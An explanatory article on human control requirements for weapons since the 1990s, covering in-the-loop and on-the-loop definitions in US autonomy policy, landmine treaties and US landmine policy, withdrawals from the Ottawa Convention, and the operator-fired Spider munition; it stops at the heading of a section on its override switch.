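# Human control requirements for weapons systems in defence policy since the 1990s

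## How weapons choose targets and where a person can intervene

A human control requirement is a rule that a weapon must leave some decision about the use of force to a person. Armies have long used weapons that would break a strict version of this rule. A buried mine, for example, kills whoever treads on it, and nobody gives an order at that moment. Since the 1990s defence ministries have had to decide which of these weapons to accept, partly because of the treaties on landmines and partly because missiles and drones can now carry sensors and software good enough to pick out a target. Ministries have set time limits on mines, replaced tripwires with operators, added data links to missiles in flight, kept crews watching over automatic air defences and required senior officials to approve new designs. These measures act at different points in an attack.

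### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps: search an area, detect an object in it, identify the object, decide whether to attack, fire, and assess the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Identification and decision matter most for human control, because in those steps an attacker tells an ammunition lorry from a bus and chooses whether to attack.

A soldier with a rifle chooses the target, aims and fires, but cannot intervene once the bullet is in flight. With a laser-guided bomb, an aircrew or a party on the ground finds the target and holds a laser on it, and a seeker in the bomb's nose steers the bomb towards the reflected light. If a bus drives up while the bomb is falling, the person with the laser can usually still divert the bomb by moving the laser spot onto an empty field. The more advanced weapon therefore gives a person control for longer.

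A Patriot battery, part of an American air defence system, has an automatic mode. In this mode, its radar finds and tracks objects in the sky, its software sorts them into friendly and hostile, and the battery launches interceptors at the hostile ones unless the crew stop it. The crew make their main decision earlier, when they choose the automatic mode and the rules that go with it.

People make almost all the decisions about a mine by the time it is laid. A soldier chooses the location, the day, the type of mine and perhaps the setting of a self-destruct timer. The mine then explodes when someone steps on it, which could be an hour or thirty years later.

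| Step | Rifle | Laser-guided bomb | Patriot on automatic | Buried mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Soldier | Aircrew or ground party | Radar | None; the victim comes to the mine |
| Detect | Soldier | Aircrew or ground party | Radar | Pressure plate or tripwire |
| Identify | Soldier | Aircrew or ground party | Software | None, beyond the weight or pull that the fuze needs |
| Decide | Soldier | Aircrew or commander | Software, subject to the crew's veto | Soldier in advance, for whoever may come |
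| Fire | Soldier | Aircrew | Launcher | Fuze |
| Assess | Soldier | Aircrew or ground party | Radar and crew | Usually nobody |
| Last chance to stop | Before the trigger pull | Shortly before impact | While the crew can still break off the engagement | When the soldier arms it, unless someone clears the field |

### Degrees of control

Two engineering terms describe where a person can intervene in many weapons. A person is *in the loop* (older texts have "man-in-the-loop") if the weapon cannot strike until that person approves the strike. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon strikes by itself unless the person stops it. If the operator fails to act because they are distracted, confused or dead, the first kind of weapon does not fire and the second kind does. Rifles and laser-guided bombs have a person in the loop, the Patriot missile system in automatic mode has one on the loop, and mines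 have neither.

The most widely used official definitions are those in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a first edition of 2012. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the 2023 wording is still the public one. It has three categories:

- An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...".
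- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** belongs to that class, but its design gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", and to do so "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop", supervised ones to "on the loop" and the remaining autonomous ones to "out of the loop". It adds that the categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is. The match is slightly inexact, because an operator who selects a group of targets approves several strikes at once, possibly minutes before the first.

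Whether a weapon counts as autonomous then depends almost entirely on the word "select". The Department of Defense defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". It counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. A missile that a commander sends against the tank column on the north road is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same missile with the same software is working as an autonomous weapon if the commander sends it to hit any tank of a certain model in the valley. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, points out that a drone also falls outside the autonomous class if it circles until the best moment to hit a target chosen by a person.

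The Department counts homing missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Both the classification and human control therefore depend on crew procedures, and if those went wrong, the missile would attack something else. This reliance on procedure looks like the weakest part of the scheme. Commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon in an autonomous way, but someone could break that rule without any change to the hardware.

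Targeting software also makes the definitions hard to apply. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that programs that combine sensor feeds and pick targets should count as a weapon system in their own right, whatever drone or missile delivers the explosive. Under the present wording, a person who approves a target from a computer's list has selected it, but that doesn't settle how much the approval is worth.

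US policy does not ban any of these categories of weapon. It requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human judgment about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The US government has said that no one level suits every weapon. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, that many colleagues mistakenly thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside the Pentagon suspected there was a secret stockpile of them.

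### Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon

Read in its ordinary sense, the American definition fits a mine rather well. Once a soldier activates it, a mine attacks without any further act by an operator. The soldier chooses where and when to lay it, but not whom it kills. Specialists used the language of autonomy for mines long before the present debate. The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a Pentagon-commissioned study, opens by explaining that forces use mines because they can delay or kill the enemy "autonomously". It also uses "autonomous mode" for the setting in which a munition goes off when the target triggers it, rather than waiting for its operator. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues more generally that the usual definition is broad enough to include mundane equipment that has been around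 for decades.

The directive does not apply to mines, and neither did the 2012 version. This exclusion does not show whether mines are autonomous, because the directive also excludes both autonomous cyber capabilities and unguided munitions, which are not autonomous.

The opposing view is that a fixed trigger selects nothing. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, raised this difficulty with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, by asking whether "select" in the American text means anything more than "detect". If it does, a pressure plate does not select targets, since it compares no candidates and recognises nothing. On this view, it is automated, because a designer fixed its one response in advance, whereas an autonomous weapon would have to act with some independence. Britain's Ministry of Defence once set a similarly demanding standard.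 According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the ministry's 2011 definition described systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", whose individual actions might not be predictable. A mine would not meet that definition, because it cannot understand intent and its response is predictable.

This view has trouble drawing a line between the Patriot and the mine, because the Patriot's software also applies rules that engineers wrote beforehand. The software checks several properties of an object and a pressure plate checks only one, but an antitank mine that goes off under a lorry and not under a walking man is already sorting targets crudely by weight. A definition that includes the Patriot but excludes the mine would have to specify how many properties a weapon must check to count as selecting a target, and the directive gives no number. The British test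 avoids that problem by excluding practically every weapon in service, which makes it of little use for regulating them. The broad reading therefore seems better, though "select" then means only "determine what gets hit". For human control, the label matters less than two facts about the mine: a long time can pass between the last human decision and the explosion, and the person who made that decision could not know who would be standing there.

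### Reasons for keeping a person in control

Governments most often cite the law of war as the reason for human control. Its rule of *distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The rule on *precautions* requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional site, identifies three different policy formulas on control among Australia's partners, all based on this law.

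A mine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, the soldier who laid it weighed the military advantage in circumstances that may since have changed, and nobody is present to call off the attack. Newer weapons are a less clear case. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and so reduce civilian casualties. If that is true of a given weapon, the law still requires a person to judge the attack as a whole, but there is a weaker legal case for requiring a person at the final step.

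Commanders also worry about fratricide, meaning attacks that mistakenly hit their own side or its allies. The National Research Council reported that American mines occasionally killed friendly troops, typically in fields that soldiers had marked in a hurry. It expected fewer such deaths if an operator could watch the ground and tell friendly troops from enemies and non-combatants. The same concern now applies to software. When the White House ordered a quick revision of the directive in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk to American troops and allies from any change that shortened testing or curtailed human judgment.

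Responsibility for a mistaken strike is easier to assign when a person approved it, because investigators can ask what that person saw and whether the approval was reasonable. If a weapon struck by itself, the fault might lie with the programmer, the tester, the officer who switched it on or nobody in particular. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's attempt to close this gap. The draft text would require weapons to be built and used so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and would oblige the Pentagon to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The record-keeping requirement may prove more useful, because knowing who approved a strike explains little if nobody can reconstruct what the machine was showing at the time.

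The last reason is unintended escalation. A weapon that fires without an order can start or widen a fight that neither government chose. The Pentagon calls such a firing an "unintended engagement" and lists coding errors, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) among the causes of failure. An enemy can cause some of these failures on purpose, so Senator Gallego's office asked whether the Pentagon had studied adversaries who might provoke an incident with an autonomous weapon to make the United States lose its bases and overflight rights abroad. This argument rests more on reasoning about crises than on a record of cases. It is strongest for weapons on patrol near a rival in peacetime and much weaker once a war is under way.

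### Reasons for doing without one

The oldest objection to having a person approve each shot is that it takes too long. Suppose a salvo of twelve missiles flies at one kilometre per second and radar detects the first 40 kilometres away, giving the crew 40 seconds before it arrives. If they need ten seconds to check and approve each shot, they can deal with only four missiles in that time, and the other eight get through however many interceptors are on the launchers. The Department of Defense allows for this situation by exempting supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and fire at equipment, not people.

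A distant operator also needs a working communications link to approve or veto a strike, and an enemy can jam it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main military attraction of fully autonomous weapons is that they can operate without such a link. The former official writing in War on the Rocks says that electronic warfare against remotely piloted craft in Ukraine showed the need for weapons that use AI. Jamming harms human control more than speed does, because a crew too slow to approve each shot may still be quick enough to halt the firing, whereas an operator with no link can do neither. Jamming is not an obstacle when the operator sits beside the weapon and is connected to it by cable.

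Human control also requires people, who are scarce. A minefield guards a stretch of ground day and night without sentries. The National Research Council concluded that new tactics alone could not match antipersonnel mines by 2006 "without a significant increase in force structure", meaning many more troops. It also warned that putting an operator in charge of a minefield creates new vulnerabilities. Similarly, a force that wants to fly thousands of drones at once cannot easily give each its own pilot. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the American command now being set up for such weapons has orders to build unmanned forces that are cheap and "scalable".

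Governments have answered these arguments differently at different times. The main dates are these:

- **1996:** Governments amend the mines protocol of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and restrict all antipersonnel mines.
- **December 1997:** 122 countries sign the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off; it enters into force in March 1999.
- **2001:** The National Research Council urges the Pentagon to develop a replacement that an operator fires.
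- **November 2012:** The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) sets the first US policy on autonomous weapons.
- **2014:** Talks on lethal autonomous weapons begin under the UN convention; a formal group of experts takes them over in 2017.
- **January 2023:** The Pentagon reissues its directive with revised definitions and review rules.
- **5 June 2026:** President Trump, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders an update of the directive within 90 days.
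- **10 June 2026:** The Senate Armed Services Committee finishes a draft defence bill that would write human judgment over autonomous weapons into law.
- **30 September 2026:** Hegseth announces an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

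## Treaty and policy limits on mines

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves mines out, so the rules that limit them come from treaties and separate landmine policies. These rules either limit how long a mine stays live, as the UN mines protocol of 1996 mostly does, or ban mines that the victim sets off, as the Ottawa Convention of 1997 does. Under such a ban, an operator has to fire the mine. The United States accepted the protocol but never joined the convention, and since 1998 it has changed its policy five times on how closely to follow the convention.

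### Time limits in Amended Protocol II

A simple mine can remain dangerous long after a war ends. According to the National Research Council, five American Civil War mines found in Alabama in 1960 could still explode. The council also cites a Red Cross estimate that mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year in the late 1980s and early 1990s, though that figure may include victims of other unexploded ordnance.

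In the 1970s engineers began to build mines that disable themselves. A self-destruct mechanism blows the mine up after a set time. A self-deactivating mine goes dead more slowly, when a part it needs, such as its battery, runs out, but its explosive stays in place. American forces first used a whole family of these mines, scattered from aircraft and artillery, in the 1991 Gulf War. Only the NATO allies and a few other countries copied them, because they cost more and are harder to make than ordinary mines.

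The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) requires anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, artillery, rocket or mortar to have a self-destruct mechanism and a backup self-deactivation feature. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with both mechanisms combined, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

If an aircraft scatters 1,000 of these mines and all of them arm, at least 900 must self-destruct by day 30, leaving at most 100 live. By day 120 at most one may still function, so if only 900 self-destructed, dead batteries must disable 99 of the remaining 100.

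The gain is easier to judge in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine on the ground for one day. In the worst case that the protocol allows, all 1,000 mines stay live for 30 days (30,000 mine-days), 100 of them last another 90 days (9,000), and one works for the rest of a 30-year period (about 10,800). The total is roughly 50,000 mine-days. A thousand mines without these mechanisms would produce almost 11 million over the same period if none of them failed, about 220 times as many. But 60% of the smaller total falls in the first month, when a farmer crossing the field is in as much danger as he would be among mines without the mechanisms.

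These percentages are standards for design and construction, and no one is required to verify them by counting failures in the field. They also cover only mines that armed, so they exclude a mine that landed badly and never armed, although a child may still pick it up. The Washington Times (2020) reported American officials' claim that an anti-personnel mine has a 6 in 1 million chance of still being active after its set period, which is far better than the protocol requires. The figure comes from the Pentagon, which wanted to keep the mines, and it depends on timers and batteries that have spent many years in storage. Pentagon policy now requires continued checks on the reliability of both mechanisms in the stockpile.

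An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without timers if it puts them inside a marked and fenced perimeter, has soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before it leaves. The soldiers can recognise civilians and turn them back, which the mines cannot do. These duties lapse, however, if enemy action forces the army off the ground, which is a common way for armies to lose control of minefields. Mines that throw their fragments in one direction may also stand outside a fence for up to 72 hours, provided that the unit that set them stays right beside them and soldiers keep civilians away.

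The protocol's rules on mapping, marking and clearance are meant to let people find the mines again:

- **Mapping:** The army records a minefield's position from at least two reference points, with the number and type of mines, the date, the fuze and the mines' lifetime. For scattered mines it records only an estimated area, the totals and the self-destruct times.
- **Marking:** Warning signs are red or orange with a yellow reflecting border, and stand close enough together for a civilian to see one from any approach.
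- **Detection:** An anti-personnel mine must give a detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron.
- **Clearance:** Each side clears the ground it controls without delay after the fighting. For mines on ground it has lost, it owes the new holder technical and material help, as far as that party allows it.

Armies must also warn civilians before they lay mines that may affect them, "unless circumstances do not permit".

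Scattered anti-vehicle mines face much weaker rules. They must have a self-destruction or similar mechanism, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible". According to the United Nations minutes of the 1996 conference, China stated for the record that it did not read this wording as prohibiting anti-vehicle mines without self-destruction. Governments could also postpone the time limits on older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years. The protocol took effect in December 1998 and had 107 parties in mid-2025, according to the United Nations treaty register entry *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

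### The trigger test in the Ottawa Convention

The Ottawa Convention covers anti-personnel mines based on what sets them off, regardless of how long they last. According to the text in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, an anti-personnel mine is one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. Members agree never to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear their land, with extensions for those that cannot finish.

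The protocol has almost the same definition, but it says "primarily designed" instead of "designed". The International Committee of the Red Cross opposed the word "primarily" because a government could claim some other primary purpose for a munition that was plainly an anti-personnel mine, and the Ottawa negotiators left the word out.

The American Claymore, a small box on legs that blasts steel fragments in one direction, shows how the test works. A soldier usually fires it on seeing someone approach. The convention allows this use because the soldier sets off the weapon, not the victim, but it bans the same Claymore when rigged to a tripwire. The convention therefore regulates how a weapon is fired more than the weapon itself, and for anti-personnel mines it comes close to requiring a person in the loop. However, the negotiators aimed to spare civilians, and they set no standard for what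 the operator must see or know before firing.

Most anti-vehicle mines are lawful because a vehicle sets them off. Under the convention, such a mine does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tampers with it or otherwise disturbs it on purpose. A mine labelled "anti-vehicle" with a fuze that a walking person can trip is a harder case, but on a plain reading it meets the definition of a banned mine. The convention also does not limit how long an anti-vehicle mine may stay live.

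According to the National Research Council, the Mine Ban Treaty did not exempt self-destructing mines because they still fit its definition of an anti-personnel mine and the negotiators wanted no exceptions. The Council adds that only the United States and a few western European countries held many of these mines, and that exempting them might have led other countries to demand exemptions of their own. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exemption for Korea and for a new definition that would permit "mixed" systems, in which anti-personnel mines protect anti-tank mines from soldiers trying to clear them. According to the Arms Control Association, the other governments overwhelmingly rejected these proposals.

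### Whether self-destructing mines are more humane than their replacements

In 2001 a National Research Council committee concluded that some alternatives that seemed to comply with the Ottawa Convention may be "less humane" than the self-destructing mines the United States already had. The committee described those mines as no more dangerous to civilians than other weapons of war, and thought the best course was to keep them if the United States decided not to join the convention.

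The committee's argument is strongest on what a weapon leaves behind. It looked at air-delivered precision weapons for stopping tanks and worried that unexploded ones could be worse than leftover self-destructing mines. For example, if 1,000 small bomblets replaced the 1,000 mines and 2% failed to explode, 20 would remain on the ground with nothing to disarm them. The protocol would allow at most one of the mines to still work after 120 days. By this measure, the bomblets are worse if more than one in a thousand fails. The convention also permits anti-vehicle mines without timers, which can likewise kill people years later.

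That comparison leaves out the days when the mines are live. An aircrew chooses the tank column it attacks, but a scattered mine hits whoever sets it off. The committee also lacked the time and money to run its own simulations, so it used a score sheet and called the result "admittedly subjective". However, it expected one lawful replacement, an operator-fired munition later called Spider, to cause fewer civilian and friendly casualties than the old mines without timers, provided that the design had no switch allowing it to fire without an operator.

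Supporters of the treaty reply that a mine with a timer still cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. When the United States loosened its mine policy in 2020, Juan Carlos Ruan, the director of the treaty's secretariat, responded that "there is no such thing as responsible use of anti-personnel mines". Supporters can also point out that nobody aims the explosion when a mine self-destructs.

In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Iranian state media showed images of mines on the ground. Bellingcat, an open-source reporting group, cited three weapons experts who thought they were American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines. Aircraft drop these mines from the Gator system, and the United States is the only warring party known to have it. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. The mine reacts to the magnetic signature of a large vehicle, but experts told The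 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it can also go off when a civilian moves it, and that it may self-destruct hours or days after it lands. A civilian who finds one cannot tell which self-destruct time the crew chose. The shortest is four hours, according to TWZ's *Is The U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026).

Human Rights Watch said in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) that some of the mines lay close to villages, and asked the Pentagon whether, when and where it had used them. The Gator system can also deliver anti-personnel mines, but the group identified only the anti-tank type in the images, which a member of the Ottawa Convention could lawfully have dropped.

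The committee was probably right about the danger that some replacements would leave after a war. The strongest counterargument is the negotiators' concern about exemptions. A timer success rate of 999,994 in a million applies to one country's production, and a treaty that allowed "reliable" mines would have required someone to inspect every other country's factories.

### American landmine policy since 1996

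American presidents since the 1990s have agreed that "persistent" mines, the Pentagon's term for mines that stay live indefinitely, should be eliminated, but they have disagreed about whether self-destructing anti-personnel mines are acceptable outside Korea.

| Policy | Anti-personnel mines allowed outside Korea | Anti-personnel mines allowed in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996–98 | Self-destructing; after 2003 only in mixed systems | All types until a replacement was ready, with 2006 as the target |
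| Bush, 2004 | Self-destructing, with no end date | Persistent until the end of 2010, then only self-destructing |
| Obama, 2014 | None | Self-destructing |
| Trump, 2020 | Self-destructing | Self-destructing |
| Biden, 2022 | None | Self-destructing |
| Trump, 2025 | Self-destructing | Self-destructing |

President Clinton gave up persistent anti-personnel mines outside Korea in 1996, and the United States later destroyed about three million of them. After the failure at Oslo, he promised to sign the Ottawa Convention by 2006 if the Pentagon had found and fielded suitable alternatives by then. His generals were the main obstacle. The National Research Council quotes General John Tilelli, who commanded American forces in Korea, telling Congress that mines were "absolutely vital" there because his troops expected to face a much larger enemy, with little warning, a short distance from Seoul.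 General Wesley Clark, the American commander in Europe, also wanted to keep self-destructing mines. But fifteen senior retired officers had told Clinton in a 1996 open letter that a ban would be "not only humane, but also militarily responsible".

In 2004, President George W. Bush dropped the goal of joining the Ottawa Convention. His administration argued that the humanitarian harm came from persistent mines, which stay active long after they are laid, and that mines that reliably destroyed themselves did not need to be banned. It extended this reasoning to anti-vehicle mines and promised to stop using persistent ones after 2010. In that respect, American policy became stricter than the Convention, which does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

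The Obama administration moved back towards the treaty. In June 2014 it stopped producing and buying anti-personnel mines and said it was "diligently" looking for a way to join eventually, Just Security reported. It also promised not to use the mines, or help others use them, outside Korea. According to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*, a critical account from a Washington think tank, a presidential directive formalised this policy in 2016. The exception for Korea rested on the same military case that Tilelli had made.

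President Trump cancelled that directive in January 2020. The White House argued that the limits could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage" in a war. The Department of Defense's replacement policy drew on an internal study completed in 2018 and let the senior commander in each region decide whether to use self-destructing mines.

President Biden reversed this. In June 2022 his administration promised to follow the convention's key provisions everywhere except on the Korean Peninsula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). It argued that these mines go on harming civilians, including children, long after the fighting stops. In November 2024 Biden nonetheless agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed things that would help slow the Russian advance (Mutalov,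 *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, 2024). Officials called the decision a "limited exception".

The policy in force now is an interim one that Pete Hegseth signed on 2 December 2025, after Trump had rescinded Biden's. In a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, Hegseth argued that mines slow an enemy down, steer it into places where American fire can reach it, and do so with fewer troops. The main rules are these:

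- American forces may use only mines with both self-destruction and self-deactivation, and every activated mine must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days. This covers hand-laid and anti-vehicle mines too, so it goes further than the protocol.
- There are no express geographic limits.
- Regional commanders approve the use of mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and inform the Secretary as soon as practicable after they have given approval.
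- The services scrap only mines that are unsafe or no longer work.

Some of this repeats the 2020 policy almost word for word, including a sentence in which the Secretary says he is confident that commanders will judge properly when mines are necessary. The human decision it requires is approval to lay a minefield. One clause points towards closer control by allowing the services to buy systems that an operator can switch on remotely when a threat is near and switch off when it has passed. That would shorten the uncontrolled period from weeks to perhaps hours, although the munition might still be triggered by its victim while it was on, as older mines are.

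Amnesty International USA objected that the change would endanger civilians and, by weakening the prohibition, make the United States and its partners less safe. Hegseth's memorandum gave officials 90 days, until early March 2026, to recommend a permanent policy. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one, and the interim policy lasts until Hegseth signs a replacement.

The United States has used banned mines much less often than these reversals suggest. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) lists only one American use since the convention, a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The policies have probably had more effect on what the United States stockpiles and sells, and on the example it sets.

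### Withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention

For most of its history, the convention gained members and reduced the danger from mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), citing the campaigners' annual survey, Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and that the number of countries with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

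In 2025 five states bordering Russia gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, followed by Finland's in early 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. All five cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland had been a reluctant member from the start and joined only in 2012. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, from the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's withdrawal mainly to new Finnish assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the experience of Ukraine. It also mentions political change in Finland and the United States, and Finland's demographic and economic circumstances.

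The convention's exit clause helps explain the timing. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the country is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains a member until the conflict is over. A government that expects to need mines therefore has to leave while still at peace.

Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Convention, was too late to withdraw. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention for the length of the war. The other members rejected this in Geneva that December, declaring that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Landmine Monitor (2025) also calls the attempted suspension unlawful. This reading of the text is correct, but it holds a country under invasion to a rule that its invader never accepted, and other governments bordering Russia could see that.

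At the Geneva meeting, members expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals and called them a setback. Abramson reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too mild. Some delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security worries, while others denied that any military use could outweigh the harm to people. The withdrawals also create a practical problem within NATO. Sweden remains in the convention and interprets it strictly, but it has close defence ties with Finland, so the two armies must work out how to fight together when only Finland's may have anything to do with anti-personnel mines.

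Finland, Lithuania and Poland quickly made plans to produce new mines. In October 2026, Finland announced that it would make a million anti-personnel mines at home, according to *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026). In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) objects that the plan will endanger civilians and weaken their legal protection.

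Campaigners also cite rising casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and that at least 84% of them were civilians. This total includes victims of other explosive remnants of war, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria. The figures are good evidence of what mines do in civil wars, but weak evidence about the five countries that left the treaty, since their withdrawals came at the end of 2025 or later. The case against those withdrawals depends on a forecast that other governments will follow, or that the five countries' minefields will eventually kill their own people.

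The convention now has 162 members. The five that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, which does not ban mines set off by their victims but limits where they may be laid and how long they may stay active. Finnish mines scattered by artillery or aircraft must meet the 30-day and 120-day standards. Finnish soldiers may lay mines without timers by hand, but only inside a marked and fenced area that they watch and later clear. If Russian troops overran such a field, Finland's duties there would lapse until it retook the ground, and the protocol would require the Russians to maintain the fences and signs as far as they could.

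## Replacing the tripwire with an operator: the Spider munition

The Ottawa Convention allows an army to kill people with a small hidden munition as long as an operator sets it off. In the late 1990s the Pentagon began to develop one, later called Spider. When someone touches one of its tripwires, a soldier receives a signal and decides whether to fire. For about its first ten years, the design also had a software setting that let the victim set off the munition. The dispute over that setting, which is unusually well documented, was about whether an operator should stay in control during an emergency.

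### The search for alternatives

President Clinton's promise to join the convention by 2006 depended on finding alternatives to anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 the Pentagon began looking for them on three tracks. Track I covered replacements that could be ready soonest, chiefly for the M14 and M16, the hand-laid mines without timers that American forces kept for Korea. The Pentagon gave Track II to DARPA, its agency for high-risk research. One of DARPA's ideas was a "self-healing" minefield, whose anti-tank mines would move to close a gap the enemy had cleared. Track III was a search for a successor to mixed systems of anti-personnel and anti-tank mines.

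Track I produced two projects. One, RADAM, would have packed existing anti-tank and anti-personnel mines into a single artillery shell. The National Research Council advised the Pentagon to stop the project because it would turn anti-tank mines that the convention allowed into a munition that it banned. According to Human Rights Watch, RADAM cost $12.1 million and produced no munitions.

The other project was the Non-Self-Destruct Alternative, or NSD-A, which became Spider. The Pentagon designed it for protective minefields in Korea, which lie directly in front of friendly positions. Soldiers have to place it by hand, so it is of little use further out. In 2001 the Council urged the Pentagon to pursue it "aggressively" so that it would be ready by 2006.

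### How an engagement works

The main part of a Spider field is the munition control unit, a device that soldiers set on the ground and load with up to six miniature grenade launchers. An engagement goes as follows:

1. The operator switches the field on, and containers shoot out tripwires, six from each.
2. Someone touches a wire. Nothing explodes, but the control unit sends an encrypted signal to the operator's control station, a rugged laptop with a touchscreen. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* gives the range as about 1.5 kilometres, or 4 kilometres with a relay.
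3. The operator finds out who touched the wire. The signal shows only that something disturbed it, so the operator relies on soldiers in observation and listening posts.
4. The operator fires one munition, fires several at once or holds fire. Soldiers can also connect Claymores, or a crowd-control munition that fires rubber balls, which gives the operator a choice short of killing.
5. When the unit moves on, soldiers collect the control units for reuse. Self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms are there for any they leave behind.

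An old mine and Spider can both detect a person with a wire, but Spider leaves an operator to check the target and decide whether to fire. Gourley (2016), in *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)*, quotes the Army's product manager, Lieutenant Colonel O'Neal Williams, as saying that a person "has to actually press the button to detonate it". The convention requires a person to fire the munition but not to check the target first, so an operator who fired at every signal would satisfy its definition, though not the law of war. The protection for civilians therefore comes mostly from the observation posts and the unit's rules on when to fire. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) accepts the Army's claim that Spider is not a landmine only on the condition that a person stays in control and soldiers pick up the munitions afterwards.

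Published figures for the size of a field differ because they describe different designs. Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines* (2005), based on Pentagon budget papers, describes a control station that monitors up to 84 munitions. *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, the fiscal year 2007 yearly report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a later design with up to 63 control units and six launchers each, or 378 grenades. In both designs, one control station handles the whole field.

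### Five weaknesses of an operator

The National Research Council thought that an operator would meet humanitarian concerns and reduce fratricide. It also listed five new vulnerabilities:

- **Loss of the operator:** If the enemy kills or disables the operator, the field stops working.
- **Loss of the link:** The enemy can disrupt communications between the operator and the munitions.
- **Overload:** One person may struggle to process a large amount of data in the stress and chaos of an attack.
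- **Poor visibility:** Bad weather or difficult terrain can degrade some sensors, such as video cameras.
- **Electromagnetic pulse:** A burst of energy that damages electronics could knock out the sensors and radios.

A mechanical mine such as the M14 has none of these problems. When an operator-fired field fails in one of these ways, its munitions usually don't detonate, so a farmer who wanders in is unlikely to be hurt, but the soldiers behind the field lose its protection. The first three failures are also most likely in a heavy attack, when those soldiers need the field most.

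According to the Council's report, its committee also spent a good deal of time on whether a remote operator could stay alert and then control the field once an attack began. Hours of watching a quiet screen would prepare an operator poorly for a few minutes in which every wire trips at once. The committee suggested placing a belt of sensors further out, so that soldiers would have time to assess an intruder and would not need to be fully alert at every moment, but the Pentagon had no funded programme to build one. The committee also warned that protecting the link to every munition from jamming might cost too much, and told the Pentagon to expect some loss of performance.

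### The dispute over the battlefield override switch

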